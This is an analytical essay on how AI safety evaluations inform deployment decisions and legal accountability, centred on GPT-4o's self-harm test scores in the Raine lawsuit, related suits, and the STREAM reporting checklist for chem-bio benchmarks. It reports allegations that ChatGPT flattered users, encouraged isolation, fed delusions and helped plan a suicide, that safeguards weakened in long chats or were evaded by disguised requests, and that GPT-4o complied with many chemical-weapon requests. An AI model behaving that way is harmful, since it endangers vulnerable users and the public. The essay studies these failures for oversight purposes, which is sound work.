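# Purposes of AI safety evaluations: informing deployment decisions and holding developers accountable

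## What deployment decisions and accountability each need from a safety evaluation

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, mostly before release. Their own staff run many of these tests, and government institutes and outside contractors run others. People deciding whether to release, buy, restrict or withdraw a model use the results to estimate what will happen once it is deployed. If somebody comes to harm, a court or regulator judging the developer uses the results as evidence of what the developer knew and how it acted.

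Governments have written such tests into their policies without settling what the word "evaluation" covers. *Under the radar?* (2024), a report from the British Ada Lovelace Institute that drew on interviews with 16 experts, found a narrow usage, limited to tests of a model's outputs, and a broad one that includes effects on users and society. The broad usage suits a comparison of the two purposes. In that sense, a safety evaluation is a structured test or investigation of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or did, where harm is at stake.

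### Tests and the documents that report them

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can do with those outputs. Grading a chatbot's answers to a fixed list of virology questions is a test of outputs. An "uplift study" tests what people can do with them. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which participants try to complete steps of a protocol for making a pathogen, some with an AI model and others with only web search. The difference between the two groups' results indicates how much the model adds to the risk.

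A score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do by rewording prompts, training the model further or giving it software tools. If elicitation is weak, the score can fall far below what the model is capable of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another team gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

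Pre-mitigation results are measured without the refusals, filters and other protections that users will encounter, and post-mitigation results are measured with them. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions before its developer adds safeguards and 2 afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum says that testing before mitigations shows which safeguards the model needs, while testing after them guides deployment decisions. That division seems a little too simple, because further training by a user can override built-in safety features. A developer that plans to let outsiders retrain its model therefore also needs the pre-mitigation results to decide whether to release it.

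The public gets most of this information from two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, describes a model's safety tests and safeguards and is published with the model. An entry might give the two chemistry scores above and describe the filter that accounts for the difference. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results trigger which safeguards. It might require the company to tighten security around a model before releasing it if the model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

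### The deployment decision

Four kinds of people make deployment decisions, and each has to consider different uses of the model. The developer builds the model, decides whether to release it and with what protections, and has to consider everyone who might use it. A deployer puts the model to use in a product or organisation. For example, a pharmacy chain that adds a chatbot to its website needs to know how the model will behave with the chain's customers and instructions. A user decides whether to rely on the model for a particular task. A regulator with the power to block or withdraw models has to consider the whole market, including uses the developer never planned.

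Deployment decisions need a forecast of how a model will behave in use, and a test supplies one only under certain conditions. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, one can expect similar performance on other questions from the same set. Real tasks come from outside that set, so the expectation may not hold for them. CSET notes that because nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, testers measure a proxy, such as planning time, and must then judge what it implies about actual risk. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, even small changes to an application built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a deployer who has customised a model cannot simply rely on the developer's results.

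People deciding whether to release a model would often benefit most from knowing the worst it could do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current tests cannot establish this. The tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. The argument is strong for dangerous abilities that a determined attacker would work to bring out. It is weaker for ordinary errors in everyday use, because a large sample of realistic conversations gives a fair estimate of how often they occur.

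Even a good forecast may not change what a company does. People the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed in early 2024 said that evaluations did not always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or release decisions. The institute also ranked the ways regulators could use evaluations by how workable it thought they were at the time, and it put investigating a particular model or company ahead of mandatory testing before a model goes on sale. By that ranking, existing tests were closer to being usable for scrutinising developers than for licensing models.

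### Accountability

Scrutiny of a company becomes accountability when somebody can demand answers and act on them. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much later work uses this definition. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, where he thought the word had come to mean little more than good governance, and his definition is narrower. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or an order to pay damages, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not follow in every case, but Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences an actor is only providing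 information.

That last condition excludes much of what is called accountability in AI. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for a forum but insufficient by itself, because publishing information does not put it before a body that can question the publisher. A system card provides transparency even if nobody has the power to follow it up. It becomes part of an accountability relation once a regulator can ask what it left out, or a court can order the developer to produce the results behind it.

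Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and gives an example of a forum that could not get information. The Houston, Texas, school district used a company's proprietary algorithm to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and the ratings influenced dismissals and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software had produced the ratings. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm. In the cases that matter for safety evaluations, the party that must answer is a company, which can explain its decisions and face consequences for its mistakes, although Kun sometimes writes as if the AI itself should answer.

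Holding a company to account is difficult when many people contribute to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If one employee runs a test, another summarises it, a manager reads the summary and an executive approves the release, an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation liable as a whole, but they may still have to trace who received the test result to establish what the organisation knew.

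A forum needs to find out what happened, what the developer knew and when, and what standard the developer had to meet. These three questions follow a description by the political scientist Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, in which accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct. What the developer knew is treated as a separate question because several legal claims depend on it.

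### Four legal terms

The definitions here are those of California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered. Most come from the state's model jury instructions.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024) defines negligence as failing to use reasonable care to prevent harm. Jurors compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same situation, and should expect more care when the risk is greater.

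A **design defect** claim concerns the product itself, and the plaintiff need not prove that the maker was careless. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use or misuse. The plaintiff can also rely on a second test, based on whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Scientists' knowledge of a danger is irrelevant to consumers' expectations, so a developer's internal test scores would presumably count for more when weighing risks and benefits.

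**Failure to warn.** A product can be defective merely because it lacks a warning. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out the strict version of the claim. It covers risks that were known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the maker distributed the product, even if staying silent was reasonable. The negligence version, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), depends on what the maker "knew or reasonably should have known". Under the strict version, a company is held to the knowledge of an expert in the field, so it cannot count on escaping liability by declining to test. It is less clear whether a flaw that only the developer's own tests could reveal is "knowable".

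Before a trial, each side can use discovery to compel the other to hand over evidence. SacLaw's *Discovery Process*, a county law library's guide, lists the methods, including document requests and depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath. The California Courts' *Respond to a request for discovery in a court case* notes that a party can seek documents that only its opponent holds. The statute, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, also covers electronic records and the identity of people who know relevant facts. An AI developer could therefore have to hand over unpublished test logs and the names of the staff who read them. Published scores can reach a court without discovery, as OpenAI's self-harm test results for GPT-4o did in the Raine lawsuit over a teenager's death.

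### One test result and two readers

Suppose a developer tests a health chatbot in 200 conversations in which a user asks about taking two medicines together. The chatbot approves a dangerous combination in three of them, for an observed failure rate of 1.5%.

With so few failures the true rate could be some way off. A standard calculation (the exact binomial method) gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of this size would produce three or more failures only about one time in forty. If it were 4.3%, three or fewer would be equally rare. A pharmacy chain that expects a million such conversations can multiply:

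- lower end: 0.3% of 1,000,000, or roughly 3,000 failures
- observed rate: 1.5% of 1,000,000, or 15,000 failures
- upper end: 4.3% of 1,000,000, or roughly 43,000 failures

The chain may decide that even 3,000 failures is too many and send all questions about combinations to a pharmacist. If the decision depends on where the true number falls in the range, the chain can ask for a bigger test. With 300 failures in 20,000 conversations, the observed rate would be the same, but the forecast would narrow to roughly 13,000 to 17,000. Even zero failures in the 200-conversation test would be compatible with about 18,000 failures in a million.

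All these ranges account only for chance variation, and they assume that the chain's customers will talk to the chatbot much as the testers did. If many customers are elderly people on six medicines, or chat for an hour before mentioning the second drug, the real number could fall outside the range. The chain should find out how the developer chose the 200 conversations, and whether the tested version had the same instructions and filters as the one on the chain's website.

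Now suppose a customer takes a combination the chatbot approved, falls ill and sues the developer. The developer ran the test on 3 March. A week later the head of safety emailed the result to the product team, which added a filter and released a new version on 20 March without repeating the test. The customer talked to the chatbot in June.

The court starts from that one conversation, and a rate of 1.5% is almost no evidence of what happened in it. The court needs the log, and it needs to know which version produced the answer and whether the filter was working. The March test matters when the court considers what the developer knew. The email matters as much as the score because it shows who had the result and when. To decide whether the developer took reasonable care, the court will want to know what the team did in response and why nobody tested the filter.

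The width of the interval dominates the pharmacy's decision but matters much less to whether the developer knew of the danger. Three failures prove that the chatbot could approve a dangerous combination and that the developer had seen it happen, whether the true rate was 0.3% or 4.3%. A small test can therefore be decent evidence that a developer was on notice of a danger, even if it is poor evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

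### The objection that the two purposes overlap

The example also gives a reason to doubt the distinction. If reasonable care rises with risk, the size of the risk matters in court, so a forecast made for a release decision also becomes evidence about that decision. The plaintiff's lawyer will do the same multiplication as the pharmacy and argue that a developer that expected a million such conversations had reason to expect thousands of failures.

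Accountability also influences decisions made before anyone is called to account. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, but he acknowledges that actors anticipate the judgement of forums and adjust their policies in advance. A developer that expects to explain itself to a jury may test more carefully, or may avoid creating results that could be used against it. Bovens also counts learning among the purposes of accountability, since holding one actor to account in public teaches others in the same position what people expect of them. Kun goes further and treats better future behaviour as the whole purpose, with punishment and reward as means to it. His model of the process ends with an update to the AI system.

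In one of Kun's cases, a single audit served both purposes. In 2020 outside researchers examined pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants, to see whether it kept its promise to avoid discrimination. They agreed to give the company 30 days to deal with any bad findings before they published. The company passed. Had it failed, its engineers could have used the findings to repair the software, and the public would then have learned what had been wrong.

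The objection shows that one test can serve both purposes, and that looking forward and looking back are not separate activities. Bovens calls the line between accountability and policy making thin in practice, though he keeps the two concepts apart for analysis. Keeping them apart is also practical for safety evaluations, because the two uses need different records even when they share a test. The pharmacy needs a description of the test conversations, the uncertainty in the rate, and results for the version it is about to install. Once a newer version replaces that one, the pharmacy has little reason to keep the old figures. The court in the example needs those figures and their dates, the logs of the June conversation, the email of 10 March, and the names of its recipients. A developer could give the pharmacy everything it needs and keep none of the records the court needs.

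## GPT-4o's self-harm test scores and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, claims design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and unfair business practices. The parents want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. All the allegations in this case and the related ones are unproven.

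Part of the parents' argument depends on two test scores that OpenAI published when it introduced a newer model.

### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, included test results for the older GPT-4o. Some tests used a single prompt, and others used multi-turn conversations, which have several rounds of messages and replies. Edelson PC reports that in the category "self-harm/instructions", GPT-4o scored 100% on the single-prompt tests and 73.5% on the multi-turn tests.

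The lawyers describe these figures as success rates for "identifying" such content, but the figures seem to measure how often GPT-4o's responses complied with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, explains how OpenAI scores the same category. A language model grades each response, and the score is the share of responses that contain nothing the policy disallows. If the August card used this measure, GPT-4o gave a disallowed response in about 26.5% of the multi-turn tests. A model could fail to notice that a user was in danger and still pass if its reply contained nothing disallowed.

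The lawyers infer from the two scores that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". They add that OpenAI had designed the model for long conversations, with a memory that carried personal details from one chat to the next. They argue that the release tests therefore missed the setting in which users were most vulnerable, and that the perfect score hid the danger.

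### What the 26.5-point difference can show

GPT-4o scored 100% on one set of self-harm tests but failed more than a quarter of another set in the same category, so it is fair to infer that the first set left something out. The 100% score alone would have been a poor basis for releasing a product that people talk to for hours. According to the complaint, Raine was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025.

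The complaint attributes the drop to the length of the conversations, but the second set may also have contained harder cases than the first. The 73.5% probably comes from an earlier edition of "Production Benchmarks", the set of tests under which the October addendum lists self-harm/instructions. OpenAI says it deliberately made this set challenging by building it around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

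If so, the score does not show that GPT-4o gave a disallowed answer in a quarter of ordinary conversations about self-harm. A model that gave such an answer in one ordinary conversation in 10,000 could still fail a quarter of a test built from conversations that had gone wrong. In the same addendum, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 27.3% on a new test for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI has an interest in readers not taking such figures as everyday failure rates, but anyone who builds a test from hard cases should expect low scores. The method may also put older models at a disadvantage. If some of the cases came from GPT-4o's own mistakes, it would look worse beside a newer model whose mistakes were not used.

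Testers could separate the effect of conversation length from that of difficulty by giving the model the same request twice, once by itself and once at the end of a long conversation. Any drop in its score would then be due to the conversation. The two published figures do not come from such a comparison. A blog post OpenAI published on 26 August 2025, which Edelson PC quotes, is better evidence that length matters. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

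### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, almost 15 months before it published the GPT-5 card. Tests run after the launch can show how the model behaves, but not what anyone at the company knew when it launched.

The lawyers try to close this gap with the blog post, in which OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long conversations. They argue that the company found the weakness either before release or in the following months, and kept quiet in both cases. By allowing for the second possibility, they concede that the post does not prove OpenAI knew in May 2024. Later knowledge might still be enough for part of their case, because OpenAI went on supplying and updating ChatGPT until Raine's death. If it learned of the problem in, say, January 2025, it still had time to warn users. The lawyers also read the post as an admission that the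 lawsuit forced OpenAI to make. The post appeared on the day they first filed, which fits their reading, but OpenAI could equally have prepared it already.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* complicates the claim about one-off prompts. It describes four phases of external "red teaming", in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. The ten people in the first phase held single-turn conversations, and the 30 in the second held multi-turn conversations as well. OpenAI can cite this against the charge that it never tried longer conversations, though a few exchanges with a red teamer are very different from months of daily use. The red teaming ran from early March to late June 2024, so some of it took place after the launch. The card also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected tests of longer conversations in spring 2024, since its own contractors were already having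 them.

Citing press reports, the parents' lawyers also allege in the complaint that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by a day and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They say Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If true, this would matter a great deal to a jury deciding whether the company took reasonable care. But one of the supporting statements, that the testing was "squeezed", came from OpenAI's preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, so it is weak evidence that anyone shortened the self-harm tests. Internal schedules and emails, which the parents can request in discovery, would settle the question.

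### The Model Spec as evidence

The parents rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, as evidence of the company's intentions. OpenAI dates each edition, so outsiders can see when it changed a rule.

Edelson PC compares three editions of OpenAI's guidelines. From July 2022, the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content promoting self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users who raised the subject "a space … to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. The model was still barred from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The lawyers allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They contrast this with requests for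 copyrighted material, which the model still had to refuse outright. They also say an instruction to "assume best intentions" made it impossible for the model to determine whether a request was really about suicide.

The Model Spec is better evidence of what the company decided than of what the model did. A written rule shows what the developer meant the model to do, which people can dispute when they have only a test score. The lawyers exaggerate when they compare the Model Spec to a "biological imperative" behind every action ChatGPT takes. Training can fail to produce the behaviour a developer describes, and Altman, in an interview the lawyers quote, said the document records how "we intend for the model to behave". The change from having the model refuse to having it listen was also not necessarily reckless. A flat refusal might leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to, and a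 jury would have to weigh that risk against the danger of continuing the conversation.

The allegation about disallowed content also needs some care, because in October 2025 OpenAI was still testing its models for self-harm answers under the heading "Disallowed Content". The company may have dropped self-harm from one list but kept it in the policy its graders applied. If the graders' policy did change, the scores could have changed even if the model's answers did not.

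### General and specific causation

Even if the parents prove that GPT-4o's design was dangerous and that OpenAI knew it, they still have to show that the design caused their son's death. Lawyers in drug and chemical cases divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause the kind of harm in question, or raises the risk of it. Specific causation is whether the product caused this person's injury.

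An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. In a group of 100,000 distressed users whose chatbot has a memory feature, 12 come to serious harm within a year. In a similar group whose chatbot lacks the feature, 8 do. The feature has raised the risk by half, and it accounts for about 4 of the 12 cases. But the figures do not identify those 4 people. For any one of the 12, with nothing else to go on, the chance that the feature made the difference is about one in three. That falls short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in a civil case. (The feature might also have protected some users and harmed others, in which case it caused more than 4 of the injuries.)

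Evaluations can help with general causation. Testers could run the same conversations on versions of the model with and without memory, or with the old and new rules on self-harm, and compare the answers. Someone would still have to show that the worse answers put people at greater risk.

Specific causation depends on Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. The logs record his messages and the replies in order, so a lawyer can look for a point where his plans changed after a reply, or for signs that he had already made up his mind. The logs do not cover the rest of his life, so the court will also need evidence from family, friends and doctors. Under California's jury instructions, the design must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not have been the only cause.

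A federal judge has already separated two such questions about the same model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case as a duplicate. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions and violence to others in a way that caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused his. The ruling concerned only whether both suits could go ahead, but it shows that one finding about a model's tendencies may settle little, even when the deaths involve the same user and conversations.

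### OpenAI's answer to the Raine complaint

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025, mostly addressing whether ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed it had not caused his death. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

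The number of referrals is relevant, but it does not settle the allegation. The August blog post described how ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's own rules. A hundred referrals would be consistent with that pattern. The court needs to know when the referrals occurred and what ChatGPT told Raine between and after them.

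OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of use. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, he needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and was not allowed to use it for self-harm or to get around its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family disputes this account and accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter.

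California's design-defect rule covers foreseeable misuse, so the terms of use probably cannot settle the design claims. A teenager disguising a question seems easy to foresee. OpenAI already tests its models against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its rules. The jailbreak results in its October 2025 addendum cover non-violent crime, violence, abuse and hate, and sexual content. They include no score for self-harm, although OpenAI blames disguised requests about self-harm in this case. OpenAI published the addendum after Raine's death, so it does not show what the company had tested before then.

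Each side in effect accuses the other of quoting the chat logs selectively. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used portions of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In an update on 17 December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

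### The suits in late 2026

The Raine case is now one of many lawsuits against OpenAI. In November 2025, lawyers asked the California courts to group eight of them, five over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The first coordination order covered 12 cases. By 1 December 2026, the number of coordinated cases had reached 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of them.

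A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the court in the earlier case *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The judge in San Francisco may also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and whether Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, covers that output.

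Whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product will affect how much the test results matter. If strict liability applies, the parents can rely on what consumers expected of ChatGPT, regardless of what OpenAI knew. If only the negligence claims survive, it will matter much more when the tests were run and who read the results.

On 14 October 2026 eight states also sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share counsel, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe, although they were harmful and it had not tested them enough. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper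 consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

Evaluations serve a different purpose in a deception case than in a wrongful death case. The states can compare what OpenAI told parents on a given date with the results it had by then, mostly without establishing what caused any one death. A 100% score could hurt the company if staff knew the test left out long conversations, but it could help if they honestly believed the score was a fair measure.

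### Test format, retesting, versions and logs

By March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, it had since added simulated multi-turn conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm to its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* also describes live trials, in which the company saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. OpenAI said it would investigate disparities between its benchmark and live results. The live trials are probably the better guide for a release decision, because they involve roughly the usual mix of real users. A set of hard cases is more useful to someone trying to prove that the developer had seen a particular failure.

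The plaintiffs got the 73.5% figure because OpenAI retested an old model beside a new one. The comparison helps customers decide whether to switch, but it also gave the plaintiffs evidence about GPT-4o that they would otherwise have had to seek in discovery. A developer that fears such suits might leave the old model out. OpenAI took a better approach in its October addendum, which includes the August model's scores on two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance. A note explains that the tests did not exist when that model launched and that the company ran them afterwards. Without the note, a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had released a model it knew would score 27.3%.

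Scores also need to be labelled with the exact version of the model. OpenAI used the name "GPT-4o" for every version it supplied while it was changing the rules for the model's behaviour, and the complaint does not identify which version scored 73.5%. It may not be the one Raine was using in April 2025. OpenAI used dated names for GPT-5, and the *GPT-5.1 System Card* gives scores for the same two versions of the default model as the October addendum does.

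| Test (percentage of responses with nothing disallowed) | August version, addendum | August version, GPT-5.1 card | October version, addendum | October version, GPT-5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm/instructions | 80.5 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 94.3 |
| Self-harm/intent | 87.4 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 89.3 |
| Mental health | 27.3 | 25.1 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 68.8 | 97.6 | 98.6 |

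The August version scored 18 points higher on emotional reliance in the later card than in the addendum. On self-harm/intent, the October update showed an improvement of about six points in the addendum but none in the later card. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might evolve, and changes to the test cases or the grader could explain the differences, as could chance. A customer comparing models can avoid most of this problem by using scores from a single card, but a court looking back over two years can't do that and needs to know which version of the test and which grading policy produced each score.

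Retained conversation logs record what ChatGPT told a user and make it possible to test a safeguard on the events in dispute. Edelson PC reports that OpenAI's moderation tool gave a self-harm risk score of zero to the last photograph Raine uploaded, despite months of earlier messages about suicide. Keeping such logs puts users' privacy at risk, because they contain some of the most private things people write. Without Raine's logs, however, a retest of GPT-4o could have shown how often the model gives dangerous answers, but the court would have had to guess which ones he received.

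## Published system cards: chemical and biological test results

Readers could not tell from GPT-4o's two self-harm scores why the model did worse on the second set of tests. Readers of chemical and biological test results face the same problem. Developers cannot fully solve this problem by publishing more, because some of the test material would help someone trying to make a weapon.

If a developer reports only that its model scored 60% on a virology test, a laboratory deciding whether to give the model to its staff learns little from the score. The model may know more than practising virologists if they score 30% on the same questions, but it is weak if undergraduates score 90%. The laboratory would also want to know whether the model's filters were on during the test, how hard the testers tried to get good answers, and what score would have led the developer to hold the model back.

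### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which turns questions like these into a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories. They first consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The checklist applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and does not fully cover red teaming or uplift studies.

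| Category | Number of criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would suggest a model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or another model graded the answers |
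| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out the model's abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores on the same test, or a reason for leaving them out and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

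Some criteria are alternatives (a test has either human graders or an automated one, for instance), so no single test has to meet all 28. A grader marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The marks measure only how well the developer describes its tests, so a bad test could satisfy every applicable criterion if the description lets readers see why it is bad.

One of the most useful criteria is whether a developer states which scores would rule a danger in or out. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions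 is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's argument that tests cannot prove a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, as long as the testers made a serious effort to help it pass.

Readers can judge that effort only if the developer describes its elicitation. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts, the average rises to 63.7%. If the developer had set its threshold at 60%, whether the model crossed it would have depended on which conditions the developer chose. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the maximum score, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than the average.

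Two criteria in the last category are unusual because they concern the company's staff. The developer should state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and summarise any notable disagreement about what the results meant. In the example text, three of the eight members of a safety team object to the risk rating. The developer describes their arguments, an outside panel's review and the extra monitoring that executives ordered in response. Company lawyers would probably prefer to leave out such a passage. It could help either side in a lawsuit, because it would prove both that management had heard the warning and that it had taken the warning seriously.

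### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues, who had helped write STREAM, chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the researchers graded separately, and then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. They invited each company's safety team to object before finalising the grades.

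The companies met about half of the applicable criteria at best, even counting partial marks. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for an o3 test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

The companies did better as a group. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company provided at least the minimum information about some test, and for eight of those, at least one earned full marks. (The total is 23 instead of 28 presumably because Reed and colleagues counted alternative criteria once.) Each company could therefore have improved its card by copying the others. None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. Most notably, they omitted sample questions, full descriptions of elicitation, and an explanation of what results would have changed their conclusion about risk.

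The biosecurity group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, which would have hidden o3's improvement.

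A customer who relied on the card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. A court asking what OpenAI knew in April 2025 would have to consider that the equal scores may be an honest record of what the staff believed, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card appeared.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. For one test, the expert score came from a harder version than the model took, which makes the model look better by comparison. Still, comparing a model with an imperfect human baseline is more informative than showing that it beats last year's version. Anthropic reported results from a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological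 weapons without including a sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

These grades cover three cards from the first half of 2025 and depend on the judgement of graders using their own standard. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The study is more useful for learning which omissions mislead readers than for learning what companies publish in late 2026.

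### Scores with and without safeguards

Some of the most misleading omissions concern safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only tests run with working safeguards. If somebody later finds a way around those safeguards, the published score is a poor guide to what that person can obtain from the model.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* why readers need results on both knowledge and compliance. They tested four models that were already old by mid-2025, first measuring chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough that the models would not refuse them. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests a person building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and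 the other three each complied with fewer than 15%.

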